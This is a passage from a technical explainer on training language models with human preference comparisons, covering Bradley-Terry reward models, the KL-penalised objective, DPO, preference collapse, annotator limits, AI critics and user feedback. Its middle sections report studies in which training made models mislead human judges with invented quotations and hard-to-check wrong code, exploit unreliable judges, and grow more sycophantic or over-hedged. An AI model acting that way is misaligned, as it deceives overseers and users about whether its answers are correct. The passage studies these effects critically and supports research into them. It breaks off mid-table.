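The third step has to turn choices into scores. Developers usually do this with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

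$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Chess ratings work similarly, because the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely each is to win.

Suppose the tenant asks the assistant to draft a short note to her landlord. Answer A is friendly, answer B is formal, and both are good. If 70% of judges prefer A, the gap $r_A - r_B$ must satisfy $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.7$, so it is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$.

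The reward model has to learn this gap from the individual choices. It is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. For a comparison with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss is:

$$L_R(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters. The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the loser scores well above the winner. With 70 votes for A and 30 for B, the average loss when A scores $d$ higher than B is $-0.7 \ln \sigma(d) - 0.3 \ln \sigma(-d)$. Its slope is $\sigma(d) - 0.7$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.7$. A reward model that fits the votes perfectly therefore reproduces their 70/30 split.

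Developers rarely have 100 votes on one pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one vote per pair so that they could cover as many pairs as possible, even though the majority view of three annotators matched the researchers' choices more often than a single annotator did (77% against 72%). On its own, a single vote for A would push the gap up forever, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The gap stays limited because the same parameters also have to fit thousands of similar pairs, including some where the vote favored the answer resembling B. A gap of 0.85 therefore estimates how a crowd would have voted on a pair that perhaps only one person has seen.

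Christiano and colleagues also assumed that annotators respond at random 10% of the time, so even an enormous gap between two scores predicts only a 95% chance that the annotator picks the higher-scored option. A careless click therefore distorts the scores less.

### Training against the scores

The developer could now train the language model to get the highest possible score, but the reward model is only reliable on answers similar to those that people have compared. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning:

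$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much more likely the new model's answers are under the new model than under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

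In two runs of the summary experiments with the same starting model and reward model, halving the penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the divergence from 3.8 to 19.0. At 3.8, a typical summary from the trained model is about 45 times as likely as it was before training, and at 19.0 it is about 180 million times as likely. Stiennon and colleagues also trained models with a range of penalties and asked annotators to judge them. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse while the predicted score kept rising. Eventually, higher scores went with worse summaries.

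The objective has an exact solution. We can put both terms under one average and rearrange:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$$\text{where} \quad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

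The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so only the KL divergence is left to minimize. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best model is $\pi^*$. Under $\pi^*$, each answer's probability is its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one.

For the two notes to the landlord, $Z(x)$ cancels and leaves the odds of A against B:

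$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write either note, and consider only these two.

| $\beta$ | Odds of A against B | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |
| 0.05 | about 23 million to 1 | over 99.99999% |

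The last row uses the value from the main summary runs. At that setting, 30% of judges prefer the formal note, but almost no user would receive it.

Much closer votes also produce lopsided probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues describe a post by a woman who dreaded shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covered more of her worries but claimed, without explicit support in the post, that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but missed the general point. Four annotators chose the first and three chose the second. If a reward model reproduced that vote exactly, the first summary's share at $\beta = 0.05$ would be 99.7%, again from equal starting probabilities. Real training may stop well short of the exact solution, but it pushes in this direction.

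This sharpening can be useful. If answer A is legally correct, answer B isn't, and 70% of judges can tell, the trained model will be right far more often than a typical judge. But if 70% prefer the wrong answer, the model will give the wrong answer nearly every time. When judges disagree because their tastes differ, sharpening removes variety that some users wanted.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. They point out that even when the reward model's scores perfectly represent a 51% to 49% split, training without a penalty produces a model that always gives the majority's answer. The penalty reduces this effect but carries over the starting model's biases. If the starting model writes the friendly note 1% of the time and the formal one 99%, the friendly note's final share is about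 5% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.1$, neither of which is close to 70%.

The proposed remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which favours spreading probability over many answers. The solution is then proportional to $e^{r}$, which gives exactly 70% and 30% whatever the starting probabilities. In practice, the bonus has to be restricted to text that resembles natural language, since otherwise every string of gibberish would also get some probability. On the small models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the method reduced the mismatch between the model's answers and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%, but most of the mismatch remained.

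There is some disagreement about how well the usual penalty protects against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer the starting model might give keeps a probability above zero. The proof is correct, but it still allows an answer's probability to fall as low as one in 23 million. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more convincingly that maximising the average reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that the penalty only pushes back against it and needs careful tuning.

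*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a further problem when rewards are either 0 or 1. A real network may be unable to represent the ideal solution, and with a small $\beta$, training then tends towards networks that repeat a few acceptable answers. This prediction is qualitative and doesn't establish how small $\beta$ has to be.

### Do comparisons beat written answers?

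The Reddit experiment was an early test of whether comparisons could improve on imitation. The researchers started with 123,169 posts, each with a summary by its author, and fine-tuned models on those summaries. They then collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries and used them to train a reward model, which they used to train new summarising models. Readers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original human summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated the human summaries, the figure was 43%.

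Some of this advantage came from length, because the models had learned to write longer summaries within the permitted range. Correcting for length lowered the comparison-trained models' win rate by about 5 percentage points, but the larger one, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time.

The result is strong evidence that comparisons can train a model to give better answers than the ones it started by imitating, but weaker evidence that they are the best way to use an annotator's time. The human summaries came from Reddit users who had no particular reason to write them well, whereas the comparisons took thousands of hours of closely supervised paid work. A fair test would also have paid annotators to spend that many hours writing excellent summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they couldn't afford it.

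### InstructGPT's three datasets

OpenAI applied the method to general requests in InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three training datasets, each of which needed different work from the team of about 40 contractors.

| Dataset | What annotators supplied for each request | Requests written by annotators | Requests from customers |
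|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A written answer | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 |

Written answers were necessary only for the first dataset, which taught GPT-3 to respond to instructions at all. For the second, the contractors ranked answers from the models. Ranking saves time because $K$ answers contain $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking four answers yields 6 comparisons and ranking nine yields 36. Each answer appears in several of these pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed the pairs from each request together and averaged their losses.

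The third dataset is the most interesting for a developer with a large log of unlabelled requests, because it contained only customers' requests. The model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updated the model. Nobody had written, ranked or rated answers to these requests for this purpose. The logged answers weren't needed either, so a log can be useful for training even if every answer in it is bad.

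The requests came from the Playground, a web page where customers tried out OpenAI's models and saw a recurring notice that the company might train on their data. Ouyang and colleagues excluded requests that customers' own products sent through the API, so these were not quite ordinary production data. The researchers also limited each user to 200 requests and filtered the training requests for personal information.

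Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. More relevant here, they preferred it 73% of the time to a version trained only on the written answers. But that version had received far less human feedback, so the test didn't compare the two methods at equal effort.

The winner of a comparison also depended on OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator comparing two answers to the tenant might reasonably choose differently under the two sets of instructions, and the reward model would receive only the choice.

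### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is complicated. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip both and train the language model directly on comparisons. The derivation starts from the exact solution of the penalised objective. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

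$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

On its own this isn't much help, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Write $\rho^*(y) = \pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the factor by which the ideal model raises or lowers an answer's starting probability. What remains is:

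$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho^*(y_w)}{\rho^*(y_l)}\right)$$

The right-hand side now contains only probabilities that language models can compute. Replacing the ideal model with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, turns $\rho^*$ into $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Taking the negative logarithm then gives the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

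$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\right)$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \rho_\theta(y)$ in place of the reward. Each update makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, weighted by $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$. The weight is largest when the model scores the loser above the winner.

In the 70/30 example, both implicit rewards start at zero and every vote has a weight of 0.5. The 70 votes for the friendly note outweigh the 30 for the formal one, so the gap between the rewards grows. When it reaches 0.85, each friendly vote has a weight of 0.3 and each formal vote a weight of 0.7. The two sides then balance, since $70 \times 0.3 = 30 \times 0.7$, and the gap stops growing. At $\beta = 0.5$, that again gives the friendly note an 84% share. DPO reaches the same solution more easily, so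 it sharpens divided votes just as much.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on Reddit summaries with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People who compared the two methods' summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. The models tested had at most 6 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues cite several later studies in which DPO did worse than methods with a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) emphasises DPO's simplicity and stability, which are probably better reasons to use it than its four-point lead over PPO.

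Basic DPO learns only from requests that have a comparison attached, which is a drawback for a developer with a lot of deployment data. It couldn't have used InstructGPT's 31,144 unlabelled requests, for example. In the summary experiments, PPO used extra unlabelled posts but still did worse than DPO, including on news articles, which neither method had trained on. It isn't clear that DPO would still do better if the unlabelled requests outnumbered the comparisons by a million to one.

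### How practice has changed

InstructGPT relied on comparisons for nearly everything, but Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes developers using checkable rewards where there is a right answer, such as in mathematics, and preferences where there isn't, such as in deciding which of two poems is better. They can also build comparisons automatically by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one, or an answer that follows a formatting instruction with one that ignores it.

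Models now make many of the comparisons too, although Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements used to train the latest models is unknown. Human writing still matters, but Lambert reports that people now mostly write training requests or work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

Developers also repeat the cycle more often, because a reward model trained on an old model's answers may rate a new model's answers inaccurately. Christiano and colleagues saw an extreme case in the game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 that delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks, so that annotators can judge new answers as the model improves. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model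 in 14 stages.

### What a comparison can't express

A comparison doesn't record whether the preferred answer was any good. If 70% of judges prefer a courteous wrong answer about a tenant's rent to a curt wrong one, the reward gap is 0.85. The gap would be the same if both answers were correct and the judges split the same way over tone. Letting annotators declare a tie doesn't help, because a tie means only that the gap is zero, whether both answers are excellent or terrible.

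More comparisons of the same answers don't help either. Take any reward function $r$ and add a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to request $x$, with a different constant for each request if you like. The difference between two answers doesn't change:

$$\left[r(x, y_A) + c(x)\right] - \left[r(x, y_B) + c(x)\right] = r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)$$

The Bradley-Terry probabilities are therefore the same, and so is the loss on every possible comparison. No amount of this data can favour one version over the other. The model that solves the penalised objective is the same as well, because the constant multiplies the top and bottom of the solution by the same factor:

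$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x, y) + c(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{(r(x, y') + c(x))/\beta}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y')/\beta}}$$

The reward model would fit the judges' choices equally well whether it scored the two wrong answers to the tenant 0.85 and 0 or 100.85 and 100. Either pair of scores is enough to choose between those two answers. But a developer who wants the assistant to decline when its best answer is poor, or wants to send the worst conversations to a lawyer, needs scores that mean the same thing across requests. The comparisons don't ensure this, although a real reward model's scores may happen to track quality across requests because it uses one network for all of them.

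OpenAI's researchers fixed the zero point in both projects by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero in the summarization project and the annotators' demonstrations averaged zero in InstructGPT. But this shift is a single constant for the whole dataset, so the level for each individual request remains undetermined.

The size of the gap is also easy to misread, because it depends on how many judges agree, not on how much the difference matters. If 99% of judges prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, the gap is $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$. If only 60% prefer an answer that gets the law right, because the others miss the error, the gap is $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.4$. The spelling mistake then lowers the reward about eleven times as much as the legal error. Annotators in the summary project rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the loss used only which summary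 they preferred.

A comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The hedged answer to the tenant's question could cause the same problem. It should win because some tenants aren't covered by the new rules, but the reward model might learn only to favor the word "probably".

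Developers can collect some of the missing information separately. InstructGPT's annotators also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and marked whether it made up facts, although the reward-model loss used only the rankings. Developers could also include an answer of known quality in each comparison and fix its score at zero. Every other answer's score would then indicate how often judges prefer it to the known one. For the tenant's question, someone who knows the current law would first have to write or check the known answer.

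## What happens when judges cannot tell which answer is right

An annotator who doesn't know the current law can still compare two answers to the tenant. He can see which one is longer, better written or more confidently worded, and which one matches what he believes about leases. If he chooses between them by these features, the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that have them, and reinforcement learning makes the features more common whether or not the answers are right.

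### What judges notice

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark model outputs for ten types of error and another group rate the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because they take effort to find, whereas anyone can spot a refusal.

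The researchers then told models to answer in an assertive or a cautious tone, and checked a sample of the outputs themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. They also thought the cautious outputs contained more factual errors than ordinary outputs, but the researchers counted fewer. Assertiveness correlated with perceived quality at 0.68, although this may be partly because good answers tend to sound confident.

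Judges also seem to favor agreement. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that annotators often choose an answer that endorses the user's view over a correct one, and argues that no amount of preference data can fix this. That is true of more votes from the same judges, but it is too pessimistic about preference data in general, because a judge who looks up the law will vote differently from one who doesn't.

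### How training amplifies a small preference

Suppose 20% of annotators look up the law and choose the hedged answer to the tenant. The other 80% go by their impression, and 70% of those choose the confident answer, which then gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the votes. A reward model that reproduces this split scores the confident answer $\ln(0.56/0.44) \approx 0.24$ higher than the hedged one. With equal starting probabilities and $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of the confident answer in the exact solution are $(0.56/0.44)^{20}$, or about 124 to 1, so the trained model would tell over 99% of tenants to pay.

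If 40% of annotators looked up the law, the hedged answer would get 58% of the votes and the trained model would give it over 99% of the time. The model's answer therefore depends heavily on whether the informed annotators can outvote the others, and the developer may not know whether they can on a given question.

The same thing happens to any feature that goes with a high score. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if an answer sounds certain and 0 if it doesn't. The share of certain-sounding answers under the exact solution is:

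$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] = \frac{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} f(y)}{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

Differentiating with respect to $1/\beta$, which grows as the penalty weakens, gives:

$$\frac{d\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f]\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(f, r)$$

Weakening the penalty therefore makes certain-sounding answers more common whenever they score higher on average, even if their certainty isn't the reason. For example, if judges care about completeness, and complete answers usually sound certain, the model will still come to sound more certain.

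The reward model can also apply a preference learned on one subject to another. Judges may prefer answers about boiling eggs that sound certain because those answers are right. A reward model that learns to score certainty will then favour it in answers about tenancy law, which nobody checked for accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites findings that some forms of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, grow stronger after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But it notes that most studies of sycophancy document where it occurs without identifying the cause.

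### An experiment with real judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. It used two tasks for which the researchers knew the right answers but the judges didn't.

In the question-answering task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and judges had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. The researchers determined whether the program was actually correct using an average of 34 tests per problem.

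The researchers used two small models, Llama-2-7B for questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programs. They fine-tuned each on demonstrations and then trained it with PPO. For questions they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. For programs they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest ones.

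The judges were 35 freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python. For each task, they assessed the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them, and earned more for correct decisions. True accuracy barely improved, but the other results changed considerably.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
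|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in how often it was wrong. In the first column, judges ended up doing worse than chance.

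This happened even though the judges used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained question-answering model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and contradicted itself less in its arguments. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so judges tended to test it instead of reading it, and its wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. In one example, the judge recognised that the program from before training was wrong but missed that the one from after training was too, although the first passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the second only 26.8%.

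Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and judges' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The replication that failed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code behind these results, which weaken them as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. During training, the question-answering model received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but not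 whether it was true.

Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, this time giving the full passage to both the reward model and the model being trained. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the trained model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. When they kept the other changes but again shortened the passages for the trained model and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

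In a reply published with the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues argue that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The first argument is weak, because a model that can't read the passage can only guess, and no developer would want to train an assistant that way. The second is reasonable, but the original paper should have disclosed that the passage was withheld.

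The experiment is therefore poor evidence about training where the reward model can check the answer. It is more relevant to cases like the tenant's, where the reward model may lack the facts that settle the question. Even there, the effect is probably smaller than the table suggests, since a modern assistant can usually read the lease and may have learned the law. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often their repaired model would have fooled the judges. They also didn't rerun the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short.

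### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

If judges are unreliable, developers could use their comparisons differently. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies training when both the demonstrations and the comparisons are bad.

The researchers mostly used small models to simulate poor supervision. They trained one copy of a small model on correct answers to half of the requests, then had it write demonstrations for the other half, and many of these demonstrations were wrong. They trained a second copy to choose between two answers, using pairs of a correct answer and a worse one from a partly trained model. These two copies served as the demonstrator and the judge for a larger model. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries, and a mix of ordinary instructions and harmful ones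 that the model was supposed to refuse.

Supervised fine-tuning on the bad demonstrations still partly worked. On every task, the larger model did better than the small model that had written its training data, but much worse than when it was trained on correct demonstrations. This is probably because the larger model already had much of the required ability from pretraining, and the demonstrations mainly showed it what kind of answer to give. But it also learned to copy some of the mistakes in the demonstrations.

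DPO, by contrast, added little or no further improvement and sometimes made the model worse. Ye and colleagues trace this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a judge that was always right, a weak penalty worked best because it allowed large improvements. With the unreliable judge, a weak penalty let the model exploit the judge's mistakes. A strong penalty prevented this but kept the model close to a starting model trained on bad demonstrations, and no setting solved both problems.

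Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to edit the demonstrations and then trains on them from scratch. Each round works as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the requests in the half it didn't train on. A model that had already seen a bad demonstration would be more likely to repeat it.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer $z_i$ with the existing demonstration $y_i$.
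4. Replace the demonstration if the judge prefers the new answer. If this would change more than a share $\alpha$ of the dataset, keep only the replacements the judge is most confident about. The simulations used $\alpha = 0.15$.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the whole revised dataset.

The judge can be wrong quite often without ruining this. Let $u$ be the number of requests where the new answer is right and the old one is wrong, $v$ the number where the reverse is true, and $q$ the chance that the judge picks the right answer in such a pair. Ignoring the limit on replacements, the expected change in the number of correct demonstrations is:

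$$\Delta = uq - v(1 - q)$$

This is positive if $q > v/(u+v)$. With 150 requests of each kind and a judge who is right 60% of the time, a round of refinement fixes 90 demonstrations and spoils 60, a gain of 30 even though the judge is often wrong. But if the requests are all about rent clauses, a kind of question the judges in the example above get right only 44% of the time, a round fixes 66 and spoils 84, a loss of 18. Refinement does harm here because the judges are usually wrong about this kind of question.

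Iterative label refinement beat DPO in all four simulated settings:

| Task | Demonstrator and judge | Trained model | Approximate range of scores, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | 34–39% correct |
| School mathematics | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | 66–72% correct |
| Database queries | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B | 36–44% correct |
| Ordinary and harmful instructions | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | 59–67% win rate against reference answers |

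The gains were small. In the first setting, Ye and colleagues report that refinement reached 36.5% after one round, peaked at 38.5% after three and fell to 37.9% after four. DPO fell from 35.9% after one round to 34.1% after four. Three versions of DPO designed for noisy preferences didn't help much, and the best ended at 35.3%. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because these versions suit random mistakes, whereas a small model's mistakes follow patterns.

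The judge was also necessary. When the researchers replaced demonstrations with new answers without asking any judge, performance got worse on every task.

They then repeated the experiment with online workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison, and weren't allowed to look anything up. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described a kind of woodland. A later worker replaced this with the model's correct account of the machine learning method. Refinement again improved the model steadily over two rounds, while DPO either improved it slowly or stopped improving it after a fast start.

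This is encouraging for a developer with many mediocre demonstrations, but it is weaker evidence about questions that judges can't answer. Ye and colleagues note that the results with people most resembled the simulations with bad demonstrations and *reliable* comparisons, so the workers could apparently still tell good answers from bad ones. GPT-4o judged the final models, and it may have rewarded some of the same polish that impresses people. The study also didn't test PPO with a separate reward model.

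### Giving judges a critic

The main response to these problems is to give judges help. A second model can write a critique of an answer for the judge to read before deciding. For the tenant's question, a useful critique of the confident answer would include the fact that the law changed on 1 May 2026 and a link to the government's information sheet.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained such a critic, called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. This made other critiques of the same code easier to rank, because the contractors knew what a good critique should find. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used it to train the critic with PPO.

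Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring mistakes. They also wrote more thorough critiques with the model's help than alone. The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one annotator had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This comparison is biased in the critic's favor because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, but the critic still found hundreds of errors that the first annotator had missed.

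CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial ones much more often than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT fell in between.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared how well people and an AI fact-checker could judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The AI, which had a search engine, was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the people some AI help raised it to 91.3%.

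The form of the help made a big difference. When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. Search results and selected evidence, without a verdict, helped them when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Even this benefit faded as people gained practice, and the kinds of help that steered them more towards an answer started to make practised raters worse. A link to the tenancy rules may therefore be more useful than a critic's opinion that the answer is wrong.

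A broader follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It tested people and GPT-5-mini on nine datasets, including exam questions, long documents and the detection of deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers with brief explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a negligible difference on 122 test questions. People mostly adopted the model's correct answers rather than catching its mistakes. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant.

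Newer critics still raise false alarms. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that models reviewing hardware designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. The most effective fix was asking for the reasoning before the verdict. False alarms matter more when most answers are good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a critic flags 95 of them along with 30% of the correct ones. Only 26% of the 365 flagged answers are wrong, and a judge who trusts the critic will mark down 270 correct answers.

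Judges can't rely on a critic's severity ratings to separate its correct findings from its false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models from one family reviewed work by models from another. The reviewing models rated 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms. If half of all findings were correct, keeping only the major and critical ones would raise that share to just 56%. Some of the false alarms may have been real defects, though, because the study counted correct reports of older defects as false.

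About 9% of the false alarms seemed to come from the reviewer's own training data, and in most of these the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. A critic trained before May 2026 could make the same mistake about the tenant's answer and say the new rent rules were made up. A judge who didn't know the law would have little reason to disagree.

None of these studies shows that a model trained on assisted judgements gives better answers. McAleese and colleagues assumed it would, because a direct test was too expensive. They acknowledge that critics may add their own consistent biases to the labels. If every judge reads the same critic, judges who used to make different mistakes could start making the same one, which a reward model would learn much more easily.

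## Extracting feedback from what users say next

The tenant may also give her own opinion of the answer in the chat. She isn't an expert on tenancy law, but she knows things an annotator has to guess, such as whether she is a lodger and what else is in her lease. Her next message is already in the developer's records, so collecting it takes almost no effort.

However, the user didn't write her message as a label, so the developer has to work out whether it is about the answer, what change it implies, and whether she is right.

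### Five kinds of reply

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts feedback in users' messages into five categories. The tenant's replies below are invented, and the last column gives the number of cases the researchers found in real chats.

| Category | What the tenant might type | What it offers for training | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
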